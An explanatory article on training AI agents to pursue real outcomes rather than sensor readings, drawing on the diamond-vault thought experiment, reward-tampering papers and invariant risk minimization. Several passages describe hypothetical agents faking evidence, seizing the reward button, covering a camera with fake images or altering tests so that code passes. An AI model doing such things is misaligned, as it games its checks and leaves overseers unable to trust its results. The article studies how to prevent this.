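# Varying environments and sensors in training so that an AI pursues outcomes rather than measurements

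## Outcomes, measurements and reward

Varying environments and sensors in training is a proposed way to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the state of the world its developers want, rather than the readings of that state. The proposal mostly concerns systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a training process scores the results of the system's actions and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score usually depends on some reading of the world, such as a camera image or a test result. As long as the readings are right, a system that has learned to produce good readings behaves just like one that has learned to produce good results, so developers cannot tell the two apart by their behaviour. Under the proposal, developers make some readings wrong during training, or change how the readings relate to the world, and keep rewarding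 the actual result, so that the two kinds of system earn different rewards. Machine-learning theorists, roboticists and AI safety researchers have all worked on versions of this idea, some for different purposes, such as getting a robot to work outside its simulator.

The Arbital entry *Environmental goals* illustrates the problem with an agent (a system that chooses actions) whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room, and a human observer rewards it by pressing a button whenever she sees an apricot on the plate. As long as a real apricot is the only effective way to make her press the button, learning to earn presses is the same as learning to put apricots on plates. A more capable agent could get the reward without putting an apricot on the plate, by making easily made fakes that fool the observer, seizing the button, or altering the connection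 between the button and its own input.

The *outcome* is the state of the world the designers want, here an apricot on the plate. A *measurement* is a sensor reading or test result that the designers rely on to tell whether the outcome occurred, such as the video picture of the plate. The *observation channel* is the path by which the world's state reaches the agent as input, including the lens, the cable and anything else between the room and the agent. The *reward signal* is the number the training process computes and uses to reinforce behaviour, for example 1 for a press and 0 for no press. A *trusted label* is a record of the outcome that people know is correct and obtained without the measurement in question, such as a note from someone who picked up the apricot and bit into it.

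Trusted labels are often scarce, and *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) builds datasets around this scarcity. In the trusted set, overseers understand the actions well enough to be confident that every measurement matches the truth. In the untrusted set they lack that understanding, so they cannot look up the truth even for a sample of cases. In one example, a model writes code and earns reward when the code passes a set of tests. The model could earn this reward by completing the task or by altering the tests so that they pass.

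The sensors the agent sees through and the process that computes its reward are separate parts, although one camera can serve both. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent and the reward function separate views of the world, $O^A(S_t)$ and $O^R(S_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. For simplicity, the paper then treats the two views as the same and describes a grid world in which the agent earns reward for each diamond visible in a goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent collects the most reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. Sharing one view discourages this a little, since an agent that blinds itself loses information it may need. With separate views, this deterrent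 disappears because the agent can corrupt the reward function's input without obscuring its own view.

### The vault example

The example of a diamond in a vault makes it easy to compare goals by counting. It simplifies a thought experiment from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which a later section discusses further.

An agent is responsible for a diamond for 100 episodes, each lasting one night. It watches the vault through one camera and decides whether to guard the diamond. In this example, guarding always keeps thieves out, and an unguarded diamond always disappears. Guarding takes a little effort, which does not count toward the agent's score, so the agent guards only when doing so serves its goal. In the morning, a person opens the vault and feels for the diamond with her hand. Her check is the trusted label, and it alone determines the reward, which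 is 1 if she finds the diamond and 0 if she does not.

Suppose that training has produced an agent with one of three goals:

- Goal A: the diamond is there.
- Goal B: the camera shows a diamond.
- Goal C: the recorded reward is high.

With a perfect camera, the agent guards every night and scores 100 whichever of the three goals it has. Training reinforces what an agent does, so when all three goals lead to the same behavior, a perfect score gives the designers no evidence about which one they have instilled. The reward was correct on all 100 nights, but it did not distinguish the goal involving the diamond from the other two.

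There is some reason to expect that training will not settle on the diamond, even though the reward is about the diamond. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended objective, which the designers trained the agent for, from the behavioural objective, which the agent appears to pursue in new situations. They expect agents to pick up stand-ins for the intended objective when the stand-ins are easier to learn, for example because they use simpler features of the input or bring reward more often. Goal B plausibly has such an advantage in the vault, because the picture of the diamond is in the input, while the agent has to infer whether the diamond is present.

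*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in medical imaging, where a pneumonia classifier learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray rather than the signs of the disease. The paper says the standard remedy is to add training inputs on which the stand-in and the true objective disagree. In the vault example, this means adding cases where the camera is broken.

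If we freeze the camera on a picture of the diamond in 20 of the 100 episodes, the result depends on whether the agent can tell that the camera is frozen.

Suppose the agent can tell that the camera is frozen because a clock in the corner of the picture has stopped. An agent with goal B can then predict that the camera will show a diamond all night whatever happens in the vault, so it does not guard. The thief comes, the hand check finds an empty vault, and the agent loses 20 rewards, which leaves it with a score of 80. An agent with goal A guards on the frozen nights too and scores 100. Because the scores now differ by 20, training pushes the agent away from goal B.

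If the frozen picture looks exactly like a live one, the agent cannot tell that the camera is broken. An agent with goal B then guards every night because, as far as it can tell, guarding keeps the diamond in the picture. Goals A and B both score 100, so breaking the camera has not made their scores differ.

A faulty measurement therefore separates goal A from goal B only in episodes where the agent can tell that the measurement no longer depends on the outcome. This is because, when neither the agent nor the reward function has full access to the state, the agent's next action can depend only on what it has observed and done so far. Everitt and colleagues write such a policy as $\pi(A_t \mid O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t)$. If a frozen night and a live night produce the same observations, any policy must behave the same way on both, and no reward scheme can change that.

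Between the two extremes, goal B's score depends on how many of the 20 frozen nights the agent recognizes. If it recognizes 5, goal B scores 95. Suspecting that the camera is frozen may not be enough to change the agent's behavior. An agent with goal B that sees a one-in-ten chance that the camera is live still has a reason to guard if guarding takes little effort, so it will keep acting like an agent with goal A. "Can tell" therefore has to mean that the agent can tell well enough to change what it does.

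The agent also needs some correct information to notice that a measurement is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows something similar for rewards. Without simplifying assumptions, an agent cannot distinguish a world in which no state gives a corrupt reward from one in which every state does so consistently. If the camera misled the agent in the same way on all 100 nights, the agent would have a similar problem. It needs live nights to compare with the frozen ones, or a second source such as the clock.

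The condition is awkward for designers because an agent's ability to spot a fault can change after training. An agent with goal B that misses every frozen camera in training scores 100 and looks like a success, but it may later learn to recognize a frozen camera, or to freeze one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the larger version of this problem in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. If a system selects actions because they lead to good predicted readings, and tampering with the sensors is easier than doing the job, it will favour tampering. Designers can keep improving the sensors, but ARC worries that this yields systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly. Better sensors delay the point at which tampering becomes easier than doing the job, but until then the system has no reason to pursue anything other than good readings.

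### Where the reward comes from

The score of 80 for goal B also depends on the hand check. Suppose the reward came from the camera instead, and was 1 whenever the picture showed a diamond. The picture shows a diamond on all 20 frozen nights, so an agent with goal B would stay idle and still collect 20 rewards. It would score 100, the same as an agent with goal A, which guards the diamond. Breaking a sensor can lower the score of an agent with a goal about that sensor only if the reward comes from somewhere else.

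The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes a thought experiment in which the reward also passes through a camera. A magic box displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera passes the number to an agent as its reward. Past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can't yet tell which of the two determines its reward. If it tests this by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens, the reward matches the number on the paper. If the agent in the vault did the same to its camera, its reward would still depend on the diamond, because the person in the morning does not look at the camera.

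Goal C needs a separate argument because whatever the hand check finds also goes into the record of reward. A later section discusses this goal.

### Ways to vary the link

The hope is that if the link between measurement and outcome changes often enough and in enough ways, an AI will keep earning full reward only if its goals are about the outcome. Researchers have varied the link in roughly three ways, not all of which have the same effect in the vault.

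One way to train an AI to pursue outcomes rather than measurements is to use many environments, where an environment is one setting of the training conditions with its own relation between measurement and outcome. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) assumes data on the same variables from several environments and looks for correlations that stay the same in all of them. For example, a camera that reports whether a diamond is in its vault might be right on 95 nights in 100 in one vault and on 70 in another. A learner that keeps only stable relations has grounds to discard the camera's reports, because their relation to the diamond differs between the vaults, whereas a learner that pools all the nights may well keep relying on them, because they are right more than 80 per cent of the time overall.

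Designers can also randomize the observation channel. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects in simulated images, randomly varying the camera position, lighting, textures and image noise between images. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world might appear to the network as just another variation. This kind of randomization changes how the scene looks, but every image still comes from the scene as it is. If the vault's camera moves to a new spot each night, goal B still scores 100, because the camera shows a diamond exactly when there is one. Moving the camera does rule out cruder targets, such as a bright patch in the middle of the picture. Randomizing the channel affects goal B only if some of the random channels are misleading.

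The frozen camera is an example of a deliberately faulty sensor. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot's controller in simulation on terrain readings with noise, bias and gaps. A teacher policy with access to the true terrain supplied the correct action, which the student policy learned to predict from the bad readings. The robot also senses its own body and its contact with the ground, so it can check its terrain map against a second source, much as the stopped clock let the vault's agent judge the picture.

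The right answer was available in all three studies, as labels in the data, exact object positions from the simulator, or the true shape of simulated ground. Whether a diamond is in a vault is about as easy to check. Many outcomes that designers care about are harder to check, and Roger and colleagues treat the lack of a known answer in the hard cases as the core of their problem.

The agent also learns only about the kinds of fault that occur in training. It could learn from the 20 frozen nights the goal "the camera shows a diamond, and if the clock has stopped, guard anyway". It would score 100, but it would leave the vault unguarded the first time somebody taped a photograph of a diamond over the lens and left the clock running.

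Scores alone are therefore weak evidence of what a system has learned. The account of each case below must also cover what the designers varied, who or what supplied the correct answer while they varied it, which wrong target the variation ruled out, and which wrong target survived.

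## Invariant risk minimization and the coloured-digit test

Statisticians used relations that hold across environments to find causes before machine-learning researchers took up the idea. Economists discussed the principle as "autonomy" as early as the 1940s. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned it into a statistical procedure now called invariant causal prediction.

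The procedure starts from a quantity $Y$ and a list of variables that might cause it. If an experimenter interferes with any of these variables but not with $Y$ itself, the direct causes of $Y$ may take different values, but $Y$ still responds to them in the same way. A variable that is only correlated with $Y$, for example because it is an effect of $Y$, may predict $Y$ well in one environment and badly in another. The procedure therefore tests whether each subset of the variables has the same relation to $Y$ in all environments, and discards the subsets that fail. It outputs as causes only the variables that appear in every remaining subset. If each test wrongly rejects a true relation at most 5 per cent of the time, the chance of outputting a false cause is also at most 5 per cent. With a single environment the procedure returns no causes, because even the empty subset passes the test.

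Peters and colleagues tried this on activity measurements for 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of normal yeast, and the other of 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The procedure predicted which genes influence which others, and the researchers checked the predictions against deletion strains they had held back. Six of its eight predictions were right, whereas random guesses would be right about 9 per cent of the time. No rival method got more than two of its top eight right.

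This works when somebody has already listed the variables, as with genes. A camera image is a list of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. The number of subsets also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could learn its own features from raw input and keep the stable ones.

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the training photographs show cows on green pasture and camels in desert, so the network can do well by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The link between green and "cow" is a *spurious correlation*, a link between an input feature and the label that holds in some environments but not in others. Suppose that 80 per cent of the cow pictures from one country have a green background,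 and 90 per cent of those from another. As with the cameras in the two vaults, this difference gives a learner reason to ignore the background. Shuffling the data together before training, as developers usually do, would hide the difference, so they keep the two collections apart.

### An example with three variables

A small numerical example shows how easily training can miss the stable relation. It has three variables:

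$$X_1 \sim N(0, v), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0, v), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0, 1)$$

Here $N(0, v)$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance $v$. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, so $X_2$ behaves like a sensor reading of $Y$ with a small error. The learner has to predict $Y$ from the other two variables. It has data from two environments, one with $v = 10$ and one with $v = 20$. The best linear rule depends on which inputs it uses:

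| Inputs | Weights when $v = 10$ | Weights when $v = 20$ |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 on $X_1$, 0.91 on $X_2$ | 0.05 on $X_1$, 0.95 on $X_2$ |

The best rule that uses both inputs gives $X_1$ a weight of $1/(v+1)$ and $X_2$ a weight of $v/(v+1)$. $X_1$ predicts $Y$ with an error of variance $v$ and $X_2$ with an error of variance 1, and each weight is proportional to the inverse of that variance. As $v$ rises, weight therefore moves from $X_1$ to $X_2$. Only the rule that uses $X_1$ alone keeps the same coefficient when $v$ changes. It is an *invariant predictor*, a rule whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every environment.

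On the training data, this rule has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the rules that use both inputs have errors of about 0.91 and 0.95. But it does better when the sensor breaks. If $X_2$ sticks at 1,000,000 whatever $Y$ is, a rule with a weight of 0.91 on $X_2$ predicts about 910,000, while the rule that uses $X_1$ alone does as well as before. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by its worst error over all environments that can be created by changing the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, or by varying the noise in $Y$ within limits. Only the rule based on $X_1$ has a finite worst error.

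Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average error on the pooled data. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, it puts a weight of 0.94 on $X_2$.

A more cautious designer might minimize the largest error across the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the errors in those environments. In the example, minimizing any such average gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 0.91 and 0.95. Worst-case training therefore protects against environments that lie between the training environments, but an environment with a stuck sensor lies far outside them.

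Some methods for moving a model between environments look for features whose distribution is the same in all of them. In the example, they would discard $X_1$, the one input worth keeping, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Matching distributions can do harm even in simple cases, such as when a class makes up half the examples in one environment and nine tenths in another. A classifier with matched features must predict that class equally often in both, so if it is perfect in the first environment, it is wrong on at least 40 per cent of examples in the second.

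Invariant causal prediction also fails to find the rule, because it requires the prediction errors to have the same distribution in every environment, and here the noise in $Y$ changes between environments.

### The objective and its practical version

*Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) asks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. It splits the predictor into two parts. A function $\Phi$ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. Writing $R^e$ for the average error, or risk, in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the set of training environments, Arjovsky and colleagues pose this problem:

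$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

Minimizing the sum favours accurate predictions. The constraint requires that, in every environment, no other classifier on the same features has lower error than $w$. If $\Phi$ keeps both $X_1$ and $X_2$, the constraint fails, because the best weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. If $\Phi$ keeps only $X_1$, the best weight is 1 in both environments, so the constraint holds. It also holds if $\Phi$ discards everything and the rule always predicts zero. Minimizing the sum excludes that solution, since its errors are 20 and 40, twice those of the rule that uses $X_1$.

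Solving this exactly is hard because every constraint contains an optimization problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \cdot \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Now $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ is a dummy number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it. $R^e(\Phi)$ is the ordinary error in environment $e$, and the gradient measures how that error would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1. If the gradient is zero, scaling the predictions up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for stability.

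In the three-variable example, the pooled rule puts 0.94 on $X_2$ and 0.06 on $X_1$. Its gradient is about +0.59 where $v = 10$ and −0.59 where $v = 20$, so smaller predictions would reduce the error in the first environment and larger ones would reduce it in the second. Ordinary training stops at this rule because the two gradients add up to zero. IRMv1 squares the gradients before adding them, which gives the rule a penalty of $0.69\lambda$. The rule that uses $X_1$ alone has a gradient of zero in both environments and therefore no penalty, but its errors add up to 30, against 1.9 for the pooled rule. It has a lower IRMv1 loss than the pooled rule only if $\lambda$ is above about 41. Training error can't be used to choose $\lambda$, because a smaller $\lambda$ always allows a lower training error.

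A more direct penalty would be the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues tried this on the same example and found that the penalty jumps at exactly the invariant solution, which makes it hard for gradient-based training to get there. The gradient penalty is smooth at that point, but the optimization problem still has several separate solutions, so the result can depend on where training starts.

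### The guarantee for linear models

A predictor that is perfectly stable across the training environments might still fail in a new one. Arjovsky and colleagues give conditions that rule this out for linear models. In their setting, $Y$ depends linearly on some hidden variables, plus noise that is independent of them. The learner's input is a linear mixture of these hidden variables and some nuisance variables. The nuisance variables may correlate with anything, including the noise.

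Let $d$ be the number of dimensions in the input and $r$ the number of independent directions that $\Phi$ preserves. If the designer has more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

sufficiently different training environments, a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all environments. With 100 input dimensions, a $\Phi$ that preserves 50 directions needs more than 52 environments, and one that preserves 10 needs more than 100. The theorem therefore asks for more environments when the features discard more of the input.

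The paper's technical term for "sufficiently different" is linear general position. Roughly, each new environment must differ from the others in an independent way, so that it removes one more direction in which a false invariance could remain. Two random halves of one dataset count as a single environment because they follow the same distribution. The condition fails only for a set of environments of measure zero, so designers with truly different environments are very unlikely to violate it exactly.

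Some problems need fewer environments than the bound requires. In the three-variable example it requires more than three, but two are enough, because the only linear rules with zero penalty in both are the one that uses $X_1$ and the one that always predicts zero. But *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a case where, with too few environments, a predictor satisfies the constraint using only spurious features.

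Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models such as neural networks. Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, later proved a result that covers nonlinear relations. Under certain conditions, a solution to the constrained problem also has the smallest possible worst-case error over all environments. The main condition is that every relation that is stable across the training environments is stable across all environments. A designer would most like to be sure of this condition, but Toyota and Fukumizu leave open what would guarantee it in their setting. The training data must also cover every value of the stable features, and the feature space must be large enough to hold them. Finally, the proof assumes that training solves the constrained problem exactly, which IRMv1 may not do.

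### Coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each image 0 if it showed a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it showed a digit from 5 to 9. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test environment.

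Ordinary training leads a model to rely on colour because colour predicts the label better than shape does in the training data. In 10,000 training images, half from each environment, colour gives the right label for 8,500 and shape for 7,500. Combining the two does not improve accuracy, because when they point to different labels, as they do on 3,250 images, colour is right on 2,125 and shape on 1,125. The most accurate rule on the pooled data is therefore to follow colour every time, but that rule is right only 10 per cent of the time in the test environment.

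The link between colour and label differs between the two environments, which pooling their data hides. A red image has label 1 about 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 90 per cent in the other. An image of a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 about 75 per cent of the time in both. A classifier that uses shape can therefore estimate the label's probability correctly in both environments, but one that uses colour must get it wrong in at least one.

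Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, repeated the experiment and added worst-case training. Both groups also trained an ordinary network on greyscale images to see how well it does without colour. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten runs.

| Method | Training, Arjovsky and colleagues | Test, Arjovsky and colleagues | Training, Ahuja and colleagues | Test, Ahuja and colleagues |
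|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 | 84.9 | 10.5 |
| Worst-case training | – | – | 84.3 | 15.2 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 71.4 |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent, and the best possible rule that ignores colour would score 75. ERM does far worse than guessing in the test environment because the colours there usually indicate the wrong label. Worst-case training barely improves on ERM, as expected from the three-variable example. In the original experiment, IRM scores about 17 points lower than ERM in training and about 50 points higher in the test environment. Its test score is within about 6 points of the greyscale network's, although nothing in its training identified colour as the problem.

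IRM's test accuracy varied a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points in the original experiment and 9.6 in the repetition. The original network was also only approximately invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues checked whether a given output corresponded to the same probability of label 1 in each environment, and found small differences at extreme outputs, where they had few examples.

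Ahuja and colleagues also ran a version that is closer to a camera defect. Instead of colouring the images, they added small patches of noise to pictures of clothing, at positions that correlated with the label. In the test environment, ERM scored 20.1 per cent and IRM scored 63.9, with a standard deviation of 11 points. These tasks suit IRM because the experimenters built each one around a single spurious feature whose reliability changes. On a wider set of image-classification tasks with careful model selection, neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat ERM, according to *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020).

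### Colour as an unreliable sensor

Colour corresponds to an unreliable measurement and shape to the outcome. During training the measurement is right most of the time, but how often depends on the environment. In the test environment it is usually wrong, as if somebody had tampered with the sensor. A network trained with ERM follows the measurement, while one trained with IRM mostly follows the outcome.

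The experimenters supplied a label for every training image. A quarter of the labels disagree with the digit, as if a morning check of the vault were wrong one night in four. IRM can tolerate these errors because they are random and equally common in both environments. The labels, like the reward in the vault, still have to come from a source other than the camera.

The experimenters also told the learner which environment each image came from, and the result depends on this as much as on the labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that two accounts fit the pooled data equally well. In one, shape agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in every environment, while colour's agreement varies between 80 and 90 per cent. In the other, colour agrees 85 per cent of the time in every environment, while shape's agreement varies between 70 and 80 per cent. When the environments are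 pooled in equal parts, both accounts predict the same number of images with each combination of shape, colour and label. A method that sees only the images and labels therefore cannot tell which feature is stable without a further assumption.

Lin and colleagues built datasets for both accounts. IRM, given the division into environments, scored 66.4 per cent in the test environment when shape was the stable feature and 84.7 per cent when colour was. The method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, which guesses the division from the data, scored 67.2 and 17.8 per cent. It matched IRM on the usual version of the task because its built-in assumption suited that version, but it failed when the roles of shape and colour were reversed. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar ambiguity exists well beyond this example.

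*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) notes that environment labels are often missing in practice. Extra information, such as the time or place of each recording, can sometimes replace them. Lin and colleagues use this information to learn how to divide the data into environments, and derive conditions under which the method finds the stable features.

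A designer who divides the data by hand must also choose the dividing variable carefully. Peters and colleagues allow a split on any variable that the target does not influence. For example, when looking for causes of getting a degree, they divided records of 4,739 American school pupils by distance to the nearest four-year college. The distance came before the degree, so the degree could not have affected it. In the vault, splitting the nights by month or by camera model would be safe by this rule, but splitting them by whether the police came would not, because a theft brings the police. On the nights they came, the diamond would usually be gone whether or not the agent had guarded it, so the relation between guarding and the diamond would wrongly look unstable.

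Even with a good division, IRM rules out only features whose link with the label changes between the training environments. If colour had agreed with the label 85 per cent of the time in both, IRM would not have ruled it out, and the network would have failed the test much as the ERM network did. Varying how often colour disagreed with the label was enough for IRM to rule it out. If a sensor were wrong equally often in every training environment, training would not rule out its reading as a target, however badly the sensor failed later.

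The digits also make it easy to do without colour, the bad measurement, because the shape is in the same image. An agent that stopped relying on the vault's camera would need other evidence about the diamond. The network in this test also only predicts labels and cannot repaint a digit to make its prediction come true, whereas an agent in the vault might be able to put a photograph in front of the camera. Arjovsky and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only in a closing dialogue between two imaginary students, one of whom suggests treating episodes as different environments.

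## Where invariance training fails

The principle behind invariant risk minimization is to rely only on relations that hold in every environment. Its algorithm, IRMv1, approximates this with a gradient penalty. A better algorithm can replace IRMv1, but a fault in the principle would also affect an agent that learns from reward under varied sensors without the penalty.

### A wrong rule that passes the test

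In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a simple case in which the algorithm selects the wrong rule. They reduced the coloured digits to three variables that each equal 1 or −1: the label $Y$, the shape $X_1$ and the colour $X_2$. Shape agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 75 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment.

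IRMv1's penalty is zero if scaling a rule's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce its error in any training environment. With squared error, this means that $(f(X) - Y)\,f(X)$ averages zero in each one. Consider rules that output $a$ when shape and colour are both 1, $b$ when shape is 1 and colour is −1, and $-a$ or $-b$ when both signs flip. If colour disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, the condition becomes

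$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a rule that meets the condition in two environments meets it in all of them. Comparing the terms that contain $\beta$ gives $0.8(a^2 - b^2) = a - b$, which requires either $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$. If $a = b$, both are 0 or both are 0.8, and the 0.8 solution is the rule that uses shape alone. If $a + b = 1.25$, one is about 0.96 and the other about 0.29, and the rule depends on colour.

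The table gives half the mean squared error of three rules, recomputed from their outputs.

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | Colour right 80% | Colour right 75% | Colour right 10% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Shape alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, which does not change the ranking. IRM selects the rule with the lowest total training error among those that pass, so it selects the colour-dependent rule over the one that uses shape alone. The selected rule relies on colour more than ERM's does and performs worse in the test environment.

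The rule passes because its errors cancel. Where colour is right 80 per cent of the time, the rule outputs 0.96 when shape and colour are both 1, but the label averages 0.95. When shape is 1 and colour is −1, the rule outputs 0.29, but the label averages 0.38. The gradient adds up these errors, weighted by output and frequency, and the total is zero.

Adding more environments of the same kind does not help. Kamath and colleagues show that IRM selects the same rule however many environments are added in which colour disagrees with the label less than 28 per cent of the time. It selects the rule that uses shape alone only if colour disagrees with the label between 29 and 71 per cent of the time, averaged over the training environments. If colour were replaced by a vault camera, IRM would select the rule that ignores the camera only if it were wrong on roughly three to seven nights in ten, averaged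 over the training vaults.

The algorithm causes this failure. If the classifier can be any function of the features, only two rules pass the exact test: using shape alone and always outputting zero. But the exact test is also sensitive to sampling noise, which real data contain. In a second example, Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point in each of three environments. IRM with a linear classifier then found only the rule that always outputs zero. IRMv1 can tolerate such noise if its penalty is not too large.

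They also trained neural networks on coloured digits with the first example's error rates. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM, rather than worse. For each method, the network they selected by its training objective had about the same test error as always predicting zero.

### More spurious features than environments

The exact version of IRM can also fail. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski study a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation between environmental features and the label changes from one environment to another. If the learner's input is a linear mixture of these features, IRM's optimum is the best invariant predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training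 error than the best invariant predictor.

Two vaults, each with a scale and two cameras, show how invariance training can fail. In both vaults, the scale under the diamond reads +1 on average when the diamond is there and −1 when it is not. The first camera averages +2 or −2 in the first vault and +1 or −1 in the second, and the second camera does the reverse. Every reading has independent noise with variance 1, and the diamond is present on half the nights. Neither camera has a stable relation to the diamond, but the sum of their readings averages +3 when the diamond is there and −3 when it is not, in both vaults. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so the sum satisfies IRM's constraint.

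The scale alone gives the right answer on 84 per cent of nights, the camera sum on 98 per cent, and a combination of the two on 99 per cent. IRM minimizes error among the rules that satisfy its constraint, so it selects the combination over the scale. If someone then tampers with both cameras to reverse their signals, the combination is right on only 7 per cent of nights, while the scale is still right on 84 per cent.

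A third vault in which both cameras have strength 1 would expose the problem, because the sum there averages only 2 or −2, but strengths of 1.5 and 1.5 would not, because the sum is 3 again. The theorem rules out such coincidences, but a designer who changes sensors according to a fixed pattern could produce one by accident.

Images may have far more environmental features than designers have separate datasets. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) calls the requirement for sufficient and diverse training environments impractical and says that guarantees based on it are weak. A simulator can produce thousands of settings with little effort, which makes the requirement easier to meet if its designers let the faults vary independently.

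Some researchers have tried to improve IRM with an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much of the input the features retain. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) lists one such method among IRM's extensions. In the vault, a bottleneck would discourage the learner from combining the scale with the cameras. But the scale reading and the camera sum are each a single number, and the sum predicts better in training, so the bottleneck gives the learner little reason to keep the scale.

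### Memorizing the training environments

Invariance training may not work for nonlinear models even with many environments, although the linear results suggest that it works for linear models once there are enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues show this by constructing a nonlinear predictor. They draw a ball around the average environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain almost all of its data. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls and, like ERM, all features outside them.

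With 1,000 environmental features, balls with a radius about 22 per cent larger than a typical example's distance from the centre leave out fewer than 3 training examples in 100 trillion. The predictor's penalty is almost zero, and no realistic amount of training data would distinguish it from the best invariant predictor. In an environment far enough from all the balls, it behaves like the ERM predictor on almost every example. If the environmental features there strongly indicate the wrong label, it can be wrong on more than 97 per cent of examples.

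Changing the penalty does not remove this problem. Several groups proposed stricter penalties than IRM's, such as one on the variance of the errors between environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues' results extend to these too.

This is a problem for the principle because the predictor is almost invariant on the training data. It resembles the agent that guards the diamond when the camera's clock has stopped but otherwise pursues the picture. Both do the right thing in every condition that training covered and rely on the bad measurement elsewhere.

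Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction also needs environments that barely overlap, so that the features can reveal which environment an example comes from. Training environments that cover all the relevant possibilities would avoid the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues observe that ERM should then do just as well. In that case, the benefit comes mostly from the variety of the data rather than from a special objective.

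### Stable but uninformative relations

A rule can keep the same relation to the outcome in every environment and still be a bad choice. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two inputs can each be −1, 0 or 1, and in every environment the best prediction from either one alone is 0.3 times its value. A zero gives no information about the label. The first input is zero a third of the time, but how often the second is zero depends on the environment.

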